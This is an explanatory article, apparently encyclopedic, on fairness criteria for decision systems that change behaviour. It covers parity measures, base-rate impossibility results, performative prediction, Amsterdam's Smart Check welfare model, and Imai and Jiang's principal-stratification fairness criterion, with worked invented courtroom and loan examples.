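# Principal Stratification as a Fairness Criterion for AI Decision Systems That Change Behaviour

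## Fairness measures, and decisions that change behaviour

Algorithmic fairness studies whether the decisions software makes, or helps people make, treat groups such as races or sexes alike. It usually relies on statistical comparisons, such as whether a system turned down more women than men or was wrong about one group more often than the other. These comparisons are easiest to interpret when the decision doesn't affect what happens afterwards. But jailing someone, refusing them a loan or sending them on a training course does affect what they do next, often by design. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) proposed a fairness criterion for such decisions. It uses principal stratification, a technique from causal inference (the statistical study of cause and effect) that groups people by how they would act under each possible decision. The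 paper's running example, a judge and an arrestee, also helps explain the older measures.

### Four cells and three measures

At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether to detain the arrestee until the case ends or release them. The decision D is 1 for detention and 0 for release. The outcome Y is 1 if the arrestee commits a new crime before the case ends and 0 if not. The variable A records a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race on which the decision should not discriminate. The same notation applies if software replaces the judge. If software only produces a risk score and the judge acts on it, it must be clear whether a fairness measure applies to the score or the decision.

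Sorting arrestees by D and Y gives four cells. Imai and Jiang supply invented figures for two racial groups of 500 people each, which they label Group A and Group B:

| | Group A, detained | Group A, released | Group B, detained | Group B, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime (Y = 1) | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No new crime (Y = 0) | 100 | 150 | 120 | 180 |

Prediction researchers reading such a table treat detention as a forecast of crime and release as a forecast of no crime. They call the 100 people in Group A whom the judge detained and who committed no crime "false positives", and the 100 whom the judge released and who committed a crime "false negatives". The common fairness measures are group-parity measures, which compare observed decisions, or observed decisions and outcomes, across protected groups.

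*Equal decision rates* require the judge to detain the same share of each group. In symbols, Pr(D = 1 | A) must not depend on A, where Pr is a probability and the bar means "among people with". The judge in the table detained 250 of 500 people in Group A (50%) and 220 of 500 in Group B (44%), so the decisions do not satisfy this measure. Imai and Jiang call it overall parity; it is also commonly called demographic parity or statistical parity. The measure does not depend on the outcome Y, which is why Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found it hard to justify for predicting reoffending, though well suited to employment or admissions.

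*Equal predictive values* means that, among people who received the same decision, the same share of each group goes on to commit a crime. Formally, Pr(Y = 1 | D, A) must not depend on A. Of the detained, 60% in Group A and 45% in Group B committed a new crime. Of the released, 40% and 36% did. Imai and Jiang call this criterion calibration. Elsewhere, that word usually describes a graded score, where the same fraction of defendants with a score of seven, for example, reoffend whatever their race. For a yes-or-no decision, the two ideas are equivalent.

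*Equal error rates* condition on the outcome rather than the decision. The judge should have detained the same share of each group among people who committed a new crime, and likewise among people who did not, so Pr(D = 1 | Y, A) must not depend on A. In the table, the judge detained 40% of those with no new crime in both groups, so the false positive rates match. Among those who did commit one, the judge detained 60% in Group A and 50% in Group B. The measure requires both comparisons to come out equal, so it fails too. Imai and Jiang call it accuracy; it is also known as equalized odds, separation and error-rate balance.

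According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), an auditor typically picks one of these measures, computes it as a single number on a test set and compares it with a fixed threshold. The choice of measure matters a great deal.

### The conflict over base rates

When the groups' base rates differ (the outcome is more common in one group than in the other), a risk score generally cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across the groups unless it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova proved versions of this at about the same time.

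The proofs came out of a public quarrel over COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well for both races. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data, covering 6,150 people in Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014, and found both sides right about their own measure. The reoffending rate was 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the white ones, and an identity does the rest:

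FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who go on to offend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, as in Imai and Jiang's table, and a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both. By the identity, the false positive rate must then be 40% in the first group and about 27% in the second. Better engineering will not close that gap, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the same constraint applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

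More generally, Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ between groups, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of the three criteria. They also prove that passing a finite list of such criteria never certifies fairness, because whenever the groups' data differ at all, some further criterion fails.

All of this takes the base rates as given, which assumes that people behave the same way whatever the classifier does. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, identify this as the assumption on which the impossibility results depend. It may clearly fail in a courtroom. The table's base rates of 50% and 40% reflect crimes committed after a judge had locked up nearly half the people in it.

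### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians describe the effect of the judge's decision using *potential outcomes*, which are what would happen under each possible decision. Y(1) is what an arrestee would do if detained, and Y(0) is what the same arrestee would do if released. The observed outcome Y is Y(1) for a detained person and Y(0) for a released one. This assumes that one arrestee's behaviour does not depend on what the judge does with the others. The idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin later extended it to non-experimental data.

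Only one of each arrestee's two potential outcomes can be observed. Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986, and Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) repeat the name in *Challenges in Statistics*. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Simply comparing detained people with released people does not solve it either, because judges try to detain those most likely to offend if released, so the two groups differ from the start. Deciding each arrestee's detention by coin flip would make the groups comparable on average, but each person's other outcome would still be unknown.

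In the bottom row of the table, a released person with Y = 0 had the opportunity to offend and did not take it. A detained person with Y = 0 may be someone who would not have offended anyway or someone whom only detention stopped, and the record is the same in both cases. Imai and Jiang can say how many there are of each because they invented their figures. Of the 100 detained people in Group A who committed no crime, 70 would have committed one if released. Under the scorecard reading, those 70 are false positives, or errors by the judge, even though detention prevented their crimes. In the same invented figures, the base rates would be 58% and 52% if everybody were released, rather than 50% and 40%.

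The severity of this problem depends on whether people can offend in detention. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) assumes they cannot, so Y(1) is zero for everyone. Under that assumption, learning that a detained person did not offend gives no information about that person, and a judge who detained exactly the right people would have a positive predictive value of zero. Imai and Jiang do not make this assumption, because they found new crimes by detained people in real court data. Even so, a detained person's outcome is at best weak evidence of what that person would have done if released.

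This happens in child welfare as well as in courts. Child welfare agencies in the United States take more than four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. Some agencies have been building risk scores to help them, using models trained on whether past calls led to a further report or to foster care. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) points out that an investigation can itself prevent the further report. A model fitted to the raw record therefore estimates risk under workers' past decisions, but call workers need to know the risk if nobody investigates. The model will understate that risk for the families whom past investigations helped most.

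### Three ways a system changes behaviour

Detention affects people's behaviour directly. Other systems change it in different ways, and a fairness measure that works for one may not work for another.

Sometimes a decision changes what the person does next. Lending is a common example. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank whose model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible. A decision can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Some US school districts predict which pupils may fail to graduate and give them extra help. If one of those pupils then graduates, the prediction may look mistaken.

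A recommendation is weaker than a decision because it has no effect until somebody follows it. Public employment services now make many recommendations. Nordic Labour Journal's *Nordic employment services adopt AI in reform drive* lists training suggestions tailored to a person's work experience among the AI tools in use there. When the person, or an official handling their case, follows a recommendation, this is called *take-up*, and it is rarely complete. In a French field experiment, *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in 2022 to offer algorithmic job recommendations, and 18,947 (19%) clicked to enrol. In a second round in 2023, 30,973 out of 150,000 (21%) did so. Another French experiment, *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), made its offer to people who had just completed a survey, and roughly 63% to 66% accepted. The rate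 was probably higher because these people were still paying attention, more than because the advice was better. These figures count people who agreed to *receive* a recommendation, not those who acted on it. Price does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the Austrian study *Job seekers training* describes low participation in courses that are widely open and cost job seekers essentially nothing.

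In the remaining route, people who know the rule, or think they do, adjust before anyone judges them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies of this in hiring and admissions, with 13,342 participants. In a controlled experiment, participants who expected an AI to assess them described their approach to a task as more analytical than those who expected a human did (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale). In a field pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, the researchers posted the same event-planning job twice, once with an AI as the stated assessor and once with a human. The difference among the 278 applicants was similar (4.41 against 4.02), but the pilot is weaker evidence because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. Oddly, the applicants adjusted even though nobody had told them what the AI rewarded. They were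 responding to a popular belief about machines, which may well be false.

An applicant may adjust by changing only how they appear or by changing what they do. Penn and Patty stress that only a change in behaviour can change a group's base rate.

A single system can affect people in more than one way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) returns to the bank example and notes that customers may not only suffer from the interest rate but also change their payment patterns because they know a model is monitoring them. The bank could deal with the effect of the interest rate by predicting default separately for each rate it might charge. The change in payment patterns is harder to fix because it undermines the correlations the model learned from.

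Predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict are called *performative*. Perdomo and colleagues brought the term into machine learning from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something by being spoken, such as "I apologize". By extension, a system is performative if deploying it changes the outcomes or behaviour it predicts. The change may make the prediction come true or make it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video site that displays a clip prominently because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. In contrast, when a traffic app reports that a road is empty, drivers soon fill it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats every prediction about people as performative. That seems too broad, as a forecast that nobody sees changes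 nothing. A pretrial risk score, however, is meant to change judges' decisions and therefore the number of new crimes, and Mishler and Dalmasso show that this alone can shift the score's parity figures after launch.

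## Why parity figures change once a system is in use

Mishler and Dalmasso argued in 2022 that any fairness figure that depends on outcomes can change once officials start using a risk score, even if the people in the new cases are just like those in the old ones. Developers fit the score to records of past cases, which officials decided without it. Once officials have the score, they decide some cases differently, which changes some people's outcomes and can therefore change the figure.

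### Observed outcomes are a mixture

Take a set of people who are alike in everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, whether or not anyone recorded it. Let π be the share of them who receive the intervention. Let μ0 be the share who would have Y = 1 without the intervention, and μ1 the share who would have Y = 1 with it. The observed rate of Y = 1 among these people is then

(1 − π)·μ0 + π·μ1

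The observed rate of new crime is an average of the rates under release and detention, weighted by how often officials choose each. Suppose that 50% of a certain kind of arrestee would commit a new crime if released and 10% would do so if detained. If judges detain a fifth of them, 42% commit a new crime. If a risk score then leads judges to detain three-fifths, the figure drops to 26%, though the arrestees are no less dangerous than before. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that the population stays the same after launch, including how people would respond to each decision. Real populations also drift, but parity figures can change even under this assumption.

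Predictive values and error rates both depend on Y, so both can change. The positive predictive value is the rate of Y = 1 among the people a tool flags, so it changes when π changes for those people. If detention prevents some crimes, people move from the Y = 1 row of the table to the Y = 0 row, and the tool's false positive and false negative rates are then calculated over different sets of people. Parity between two groups is lost if these changes are larger in one group than in the other. That can happen because officials changed their decisions more for one group, or because the intervention works better for it.

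Equal decision rates avoid this problem when the software makes the decision itself, but may not when it only advises. The tool computes its prediction, R, from a person's recorded features and never uses the outcome. If the same kinds of people keep arriving, it will therefore flag the same share of each group as before. When the software makes the decision, R is the same as the decision D, so the decision rates also hold steady. When it only advises, the share of each group that officials detain is an average of π, which the tool was meant to change.

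### A loan that helps and a measure that gets worse

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate the point with invented loan applicants in two groups, 0 and 1, defined by sex. Here Y = 1 is a *wanted* outcome, becoming a homeowner, and D = 1 is an approved loan. High earners make up 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. Before the tool is in use, lenders approve 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants, whatever their sex. Without a loan, 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants would become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by 10. For a low-income applicant, the odds rise from 3:7 to 30:7, which raises the probability from 30% to about 81%.

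The tool predicts homeownership from income alone, so in effect it predicts "yes" for high earners and "no" for everybody else. Before launch, 45% of low-income applicants become homeowners (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 81%). A "no" is therefore correct about 55% of the time in both groups, and a "yes" about 94% of the time in both, so the tool has equal predictive values.

Now suppose lenders see the negative predictions and decide to help group 1, the poorer group, by approving 90% of its low-income applicants and changing nothing else. The figures below follow from the example's parameters.

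| | Group 0, before and after | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income applicants approved | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Low-income applicants who become homeowners | 45% | 45% | 76% |
| "No" predictions that prove right | 55% | 55% | 24% |
| All applicants approved | 70% | 60% | 84% |
| All applicants who become homeowners | 84% | 75% | 87% |

More people in group 1 own homes and nobody in group 0 has lost one. Yet an auditor who checked predictive values would now find the tool unfair, and less accurate for group 1 than before. Both figures look worse the more the lenders respond to the tool. The table also shows that the tool's decision rates don't reflect the lenders' approvals. The tool still gives a "yes" to 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, but the lenders' approvals, which used to favour group 0, now favour group 1.

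In a second version of the example, which concerns error rates, the tool's prediction depends on a variable unrelated to income, sex or homeownership. Before launch, the tool has equal error rates because it is equally uninformative for both groups. Lenders then approve more applicants in group 1 who have a positive prediction. Both error rates fall in that group and stay the same in the other, so parity fails again. The tool has also become more accurate, because the lenders' response to its predictions made more of them come true.

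Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, conclude from this work that outcome-based criteria are "self-undermining", meaning that a tool that satisfies one in training is virtually certain to violate it after launch. This conclusion goes further than the proofs do. Parity is fragile here, but it can survive launch. If the lenders had raised approvals to 90% for low-income applicants in both groups, a "no" would have been right 24% of the time in both, and the predictive values would have stayed equal.

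### Forecasts and simulations

The same reasoning can forecast a policy's effects before anyone adopts it. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, do this for tools that predict who will remain unemployed for a long time, which employment services use to decide whom to help. They care less about the score than about the gap in outcomes that it leaves between men and women. To forecast each group's unemployment rate, they extend the mixture formula to several programmes:

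P_post(Y | a) = Σ P_pre(Y | a, x, d) · P_pre(x | a) · P_post(d | a, x)

The sum runs over every kind of person x and every programme d, and a is the group. The first two terms come from old records. The third, the share of people of each kind who would get each programme, comes from the proposed policy. The forecast depends on four assumptions. The records must capture whatever influenced both the old allocations and the outcomes. The policy must not send people to programmes that nobody like them has attended before. The programmes must work as well as they used to, and the mix of job seekers must stay the same.

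Zezulka and Genin applied this to 64,296 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003, using half of them to fit the models and half for the simulation. By their estimates, vocational and computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by two to three. The results of a policy therefore depend heavily on who gets the few places on the vocational and computer courses. In the simulated policy, the service works down from the person with the highest predicted risk, giving each person the most effective programme that still has room. One version uses ordinary risk scores. Another adjusts the scores towards equal opportunity, which requires the tool to identify the same share of the future long-term unemployed among women as among men.

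| Long-term unemployment | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal-opportunity scores | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal-opportunity scores, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The "fair" scores leave a wider gap because women are at higher risk. Ordinary scores reflect that and send more women to the good courses. The constraint pulls women's scores down towards men's, so women lose the extra places. Requiring equal prediction rates has a similar effect. The criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues recommend equal prediction rates because they don't involve the outcome. Although this measure holds up best after deployment, using it can still direct help away from the group that needs it more.

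Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The rise from 3.9 to 4.1 points is tiny, and the simulation doesn't account for error in the estimated programme effects. Both sexes also did better under the constrained policy than they had in reality. The 0.9-point gap is the most striking result but probably the least reliable, because it depends on courses working equally well at five times the size. They won't if they help partly by moving their graduates ahead of other job seekers.

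Everyone in the Swiss simulation keeps the same features. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, let people's features change too. In one toy example, applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Applicants can inflate their scores, and group a can do so far more than group b. The developers keep retraining the tool to counter this until its cutoff settles at 0.625. The tool then classifies everyone in group a correctly, but only about 88% of group b. The other 12% are qualified people it rejects. Half of each group would have passed at the original cutoff. Half of group a still passes, but only 38% of group b does. The share of each group that a tool approves stays the same when only officials' decisions change, but it changes once applicants adapt.

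Jin and colleagues also found that some standard fairness corrections, applied at every retraining, can prevent the model from ever stabilising. They designed replacements that narrowed the gaps between groups in tests on synthetic data, credit records and images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 treated as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. In every test the researchers wrote the rule for how the population reacted, so the results are a reasonable check on the algorithm but provide little evidence of how borrowers or students would behave.

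Deployment can also make a fair policy look better. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares policies on the data available before launch and on the data each policy would produce. Before launch, the fairer of two policies may cost the decision-maker more. After launch, the effects of its decisions can offset that extra cost without eliminating its advantage in fairness, so that it costs the same as the other policy or less. An agency that measures the trade-off between cost and fairness before launch may therefore face a different one afterwards.

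The literature on this is still small. The 2026 survey of performative prediction by Kehrenberg and colleagues has one short paragraph on fairness, which cites Mishler and Dalmasso, Jin and colleagues, and Zezulka and Genin's workshop paper. The survey also finds a "clear shortage" of standard benchmarks and realistic datasets across the field.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Parity figures changed after launch for Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam's welfare department began designing in 2019 to pick out benefit applications that might contain serious errors. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out sex, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch government's public entry on the tool in the Algorithm Register, Smart Check was only advisory. Staff checked whether a flagged application merited investigation,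 and other staff decided on the benefit.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces the model's record using figures the city produced for the journalists. The city had chosen to equalise what it called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, by 14% according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

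The developers then reweighted the training cases by nationality, and most of that gap disappeared on the test data. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city had wanted to flag fewer applications, but the model flagged more, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that deserved a closer look. The city ended the project that November.

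This is almost certainly not a case of Mishler and Dalmasso's mechanism. The outcome that Smart Check predicted was whether an already submitted application merited investigation. An investigation can reveal an error in a form but can't create or remove one. μ0 and μ1 are therefore the same, and investigating more people or different people doesn't change the true rate. Applicants might have filled in their forms differently after the city published a description of the model in the spring of 2023, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they did.

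More ordinary causes are likelier, although none explains everything. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries in the wider population. A model trained on such data tends to flag too many people, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff was too low. That explains the extra investigations but not the reversal. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it is a poor explanation for the change between men and women, because the developers didn't reweight by sex and men were still worse off on the test data after reweighting. The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to interpretation. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those of 2021, and with so few applications, some of the swing could be chance. Lighthouse Reports calls the model's deterioration "difficult to attribute".

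Smart Check is good evidence that parity on test data may not last. The published support for the claim that a tool changes its own parity figures by changing outcomes is still mainly proofs and simulations. The places to look for evidence from live use are services where the intervention does alter the outcome, such as detention, lending and job training.

### Replacing observed outcomes with potential ones

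Mishler and Dalmasso propose keeping the familiar measures but replacing the observed outcome with a potential outcome, as Coston and colleagues had already proposed for risk scores. They favour Y(0), the outcome that would occur without the intervention. Equal error rates, for instance, become counterfactual equalized odds. Because Y(0) is the same whatever officials decide, a change in their decisions can't affect the measure. In the loan example, 70% of low-income applicants would not become homeowners without a loan. Judged against Y(0), a "no" is right 70% of the time in both groups, both before and after launch.

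The obvious drawback is that an auditor has to estimate Y(0) for everyone who received the intervention. *COPF* (2026), which deals with systems that predict links in a changing network, tries to make this easier by having the system log the probability with which it exposed each user to each option. An auditor can use those probabilities to estimate what would have happened under a different choice.

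Another objection comes from Zezulka and Genin, who accept that criteria based on potential outcomes don't undermine themselves but point out that such criteria still don't test how a policy affects inequality. The loan example supports their point, since homeownership in group 1 rose from 75% to 87% while the Y(0) version of the measure did not change. A measure that is unaffected by changes in officials' decisions also can't detect the good or harm those changes do, so an agency would have to track the gap in outcomes separately.

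Parity figures also depend on the choice of potential outcome. Mishler and Dalmasso choose Y(0) because risk assessment usually has a natural baseline, such as releasing the defendant or sending the patient home. But Y(1) is just as stable. Judged against Y(1), a "no" for a low-income applicant is right only 19% of the time, because 81% would become homeowners if they got the loan. The 70% figure instead concerns who would manage without a loan.

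A lender deciding whom to help needs to know both Y(0), the outcome without a loan, and Y(1), the outcome with one. Of two applicants who would not become homeowners without a loan, one might buy a house with it and the other might not manage even then. Refusing the loan would keep only the first from owning a home, but Y(0) is the same for both. A judge deciding whom to detain has the same difficulty. Suppose two arrestees would each commit a crime if released, but detention would stop one of them while the other would attack somebody in jail. Sorting people by Y(0), the outcome on release, puts these two together. Sorting by Y(1), the outcome under detention, separates them, but it groups the one whom detention would stop with people who would not offend either way.

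## Grouping people by how they would respond: the principal fairness condition

An auditor can group people by Y(0) and Y(1) together, so that two arrestees are in the same group only if they would behave alike when released and also alike when detained. Each group is called a *principal stratum*, and grouping people this way is called *principal stratification*. Statisticians developed the idea for a related problem in medical trials, and Imai and Jiang later built their fairness criterion on it.

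### Principal strata in medical trials

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin coined the term "principal stratification" in 2002. James Robins had already described the idea in 1986, and Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin developed it in 1996 for *non-compliance*, which is when patients in a trial don't follow their assigned treatment.

Suppose a trial uses a lottery to decide which patients to offer a drug, and some of the winners never take it. Comparing the patients who took the drug with those who didn't would undo the benefit of the lottery, since people who follow instructions may be healthier to begin with. Principal stratification instead sorts patients by what they would do under either result of the lottery. Some would take the drug only if the trial offered it, some would take it regardless, some would refuse it regardless, and a few might take it only if the trial did not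 offer it. The lottery doesn't affect a patient's type, so winners and losers of the same type are comparable. The same approach works for dropout, because some patients would stay to the end whatever they received, while others would leave only if the drug made them ill.

The problem is harder when some people die. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers trials that measure quality of life when some patients die first. Teaching slides by Imai's co-author, Jiang (2023), in *Principal Stratification*, explain why comparing the survivors is misleading even if the drug has no effect on quality of life. Suppose that, of every 100 patients, 60 would survive with or without the drug and score 80 for quality of life. Another 20 are frail, would survive only with the drug, and would score 50. The other 20 would die either way. Survivors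 then average 80 without the drug and 72.5 with it. The drug appears to reduce quality of life only because it keeps the 20 frail patients alive.

The valid comparison covers only the 60 people who would survive either way. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies this approach to a trial of telecare. It calls people who would survive either way "always-survivors" and the other strata "protected", "harmed" and "never-survivors". It also assumes that nobody would die because of telecare, so the harmed stratum is empty.

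Some statisticians distrust this approach. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that nobody can tell which patients belong to a principal stratum, that the stratum may be tiny or empty, and that estimates for it depend on assumptions no experiment could refute. This is a serious problem for a doctor deciding what to prescribe to one patient. It is somewhat less serious for an auditor, who needs only to estimate how often the system intervened in each stratum, without identifying the members. But the auditor's estimates still depend on untestable assumptions, which are the main difficulty in estimating fairness within strata.

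### Four types of arrestee

In a trial, statisticians sort patients by something that happens after treatment and ask what the treatment does within a stratum. Imai and Jiang also sort people by what happens after the decision, but they ask who *receives* the intervention within each stratum. They write the stratum as R = (Y(1), Y(0)). With a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no outcome, there are four:

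| Stratum | If detained | If released | Effect of detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime | None |
| Preventable | No new crime | New crime | Prevents a crime |
| Dangerous | New crime | New crime | None |
| Backlash | New crime | No new crime | Causes a crime |

The names can mislead, because "dangerous" means only that detention would not stop the person from offending. Someone in the preventable stratum might commit a far worse crime if released. The strata also need different names in other fields. Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, study Dutch teachers who recommend pupils for easier or harder secondary-school tracks. They call a pupil "helpable" if the pupil would finish the harder track only if recommended for it. An "always high" or "always low" pupil ends up in the same track whatever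 the teacher recommends.

A judge's decision can't move anyone from one stratum to another, which removes the problem that Mishler and Dalmasso found with observed outcomes. Other changes can still move people between strata. For example, if a jail improved its supervision, some dangerous arrestees would become preventable.

A decision-maker satisfies *principal fairness* if, within every stratum, the decision does not depend on the protected attribute:

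Pr(D | R, A) = Pr(D | R)

The judge must detain the same share of safe arrestees in each racial group, the same share of preventable ones, and likewise for every other stratum. The share can differ between strata, so overall detention rates can differ by race, but only because the groups contain different mixes of strata. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) measures departures from the condition by the largest difference in detention rates between racial groups within each stratum.

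Imai and Jiang relate their condition to individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. They define people as similar if they would respond to the decision in the same way. But the condition compares only group rates, so it doesn't protect a safe arrestee whom the judge detains while releasing another safe arrestee. It also doesn't determine what the rate should be. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) points out that a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies the condition.

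The definition also covers decisions with more than two options, though more options mean more strata. *Bringing Causality into Fairness* (Imai, 2023) sorts arrestees by the smallest bail amount that would keep them from offending. Three levels of bail give four strata: people who need no bail, those who need a small amount, those who need a large amount and those whom no amount would stop.

### The strata behind the courtroom table

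The invented courtroom figures for Groups A and B failed all three of the common parity measures. Imai and Jiang constructed them from the following strata:

| Stratum | Group A, people | Group A, detained | Group B, people | Group B, detained | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 150 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 80% in both |
| Preventable | 140 | 70 | 160 | 80 | 50% in both |
| Backlash | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50% in both |
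| Safe | 150 | 30 | 200 | 40 | 20% in both |
| All | 500 | 250 | 500 | 220 | 50% in A, 44% in B |

The judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness exactly. The judge detains more of Group A overall because that group has more dangerous people and fewer safe ones.

The gap in detention rates among people who committed a new crime (60% in Group A against 50% in Group B) has a similar explanation. Dangerous people make up 150 of the 250 offenders in Group A but 100 of the 200 in Group B, and the judge detains dangerous people most often. The remaining offenders are backlash people whom the judge detained and preventable people whom the judge released. They would not have offended under the opposite decision, so the judge helped determine who counted as an offender.

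The judge satisfies principal fairness but still makes bad decisions. Detention provoked 50 people in the backlash stratum into crimes they would not otherwise have committed, and it prevented no new crime among the 70 safe people in jail. Principal fairness requires only that the judge make these mistakes at the same rate in both groups.

### Identical records, unequal treatment

The opposite can also happen. Take two new groups of 100 people, again invented, with nobody in the backlash stratum:

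| Stratum | Group A, people | Group A, detained | Group B, people | Group B, detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 10 (20%) | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| Preventable | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Dangerous | 20 | 16 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 41 (41%) |

An auditor can observe only decisions and outcomes, and these are the same in both groups. In each group of 100, the judge detains 41 people, of whom 16 offend, and releases 59, of whom 19 offend. Every group-parity measure is therefore equal. In both groups, the detention rate is 41%, and 39% of the detained and 32% of the released offend. The judge also detains 46% of offenders and 38% of non-offenders in each group.

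Yet a safe person in Group B is much more likely to be detained than a safe person in Group A. This disparity isn't visible in the record because a second one offsets it. The judge detained ten more safe people in Group B than in Group A, but ten fewer preventable ones, and both kinds are recorded as detained people who committed no crime.

More parity measures would not reveal the disparity, because the two groups' records are identical. Smola and Smola's theorem that some further criterion will always fail applies only to groups whose data differ. To find the disparity, an auditor would need to know how many safe people are in each group. In each group, 40 people went free and did not offend, and all of them are safe. They are 40 of the 50 safe people in Group A, but 40 of the 60 in Group B.

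### When the criteria agree

Principal fairness and the parity measures can conflict because the groups have different mixes of strata. Imai and Jiang prove (Theorem 1) that if the mix is the same in every group (A is independent of R), principal fairness implies equal decision rates, equal predictive values and equal error rates. This is because a person's stratum and the judge's decision together determine what the person does. If two groups have the same mix of strata and the same detention rate in each stratum, all four cells of the observed table must match.

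The reverse implication also needs *monotonicity*, the assumption that detention never causes a crime, so that the backlash stratum is empty. Anyone who offends in detention must then be dangerous, and anyone who goes free without offending must be safe. If the groups also have the same mix of strata, matching cells imply matching detention rates within each stratum, and principal fairness is equivalent to meeting all three parity measures. This equivalence fails when there is a backlash stratum, because a judge could detain ten more dangerous and ten more safe people in one group than in the other, but ten fewer preventable and ten fewer backlash people, and every cell would still match.

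Equal base rates resolve the conflict Kleinberg and colleagues described, but groups with equal base rates can still have different mixes of strata because the judge's decisions affect base rates. In the example of identical records, 35% of each group offended, but the mixes differed. Conversely, two groups with the same mix can have different base rates if the judge detains more of the preventable people in one of them.

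Imai and Jiang doubt that the mixes will often match in practice. They assume that race itself does not make anyone more dangerous. But racial discrimination affects people's income and other circumstances, which can affect how they would behave after release.

Imai later added a second version of principal fairness, modelled on predictive values. It requires that, among people who received the same decision, the mix of strata be the same in each group. The decisions in the courtroom table fail this version, since 48% of the detained people in Group A are dangerous, compared with 36% in Group B. If the groups' overall mixes differ and every stratum includes both detained and released people, no decisions can satisfy both versions. If both held, each stratum would have the same racial make-up as the detained and the same as the released. All strata would then have the same racial make-up,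 so the groups' overall mixes could not differ. The conflict between error rates and predictive values therefore remains when strata replace observed outcomes.

### Comparing people who share other characteristics

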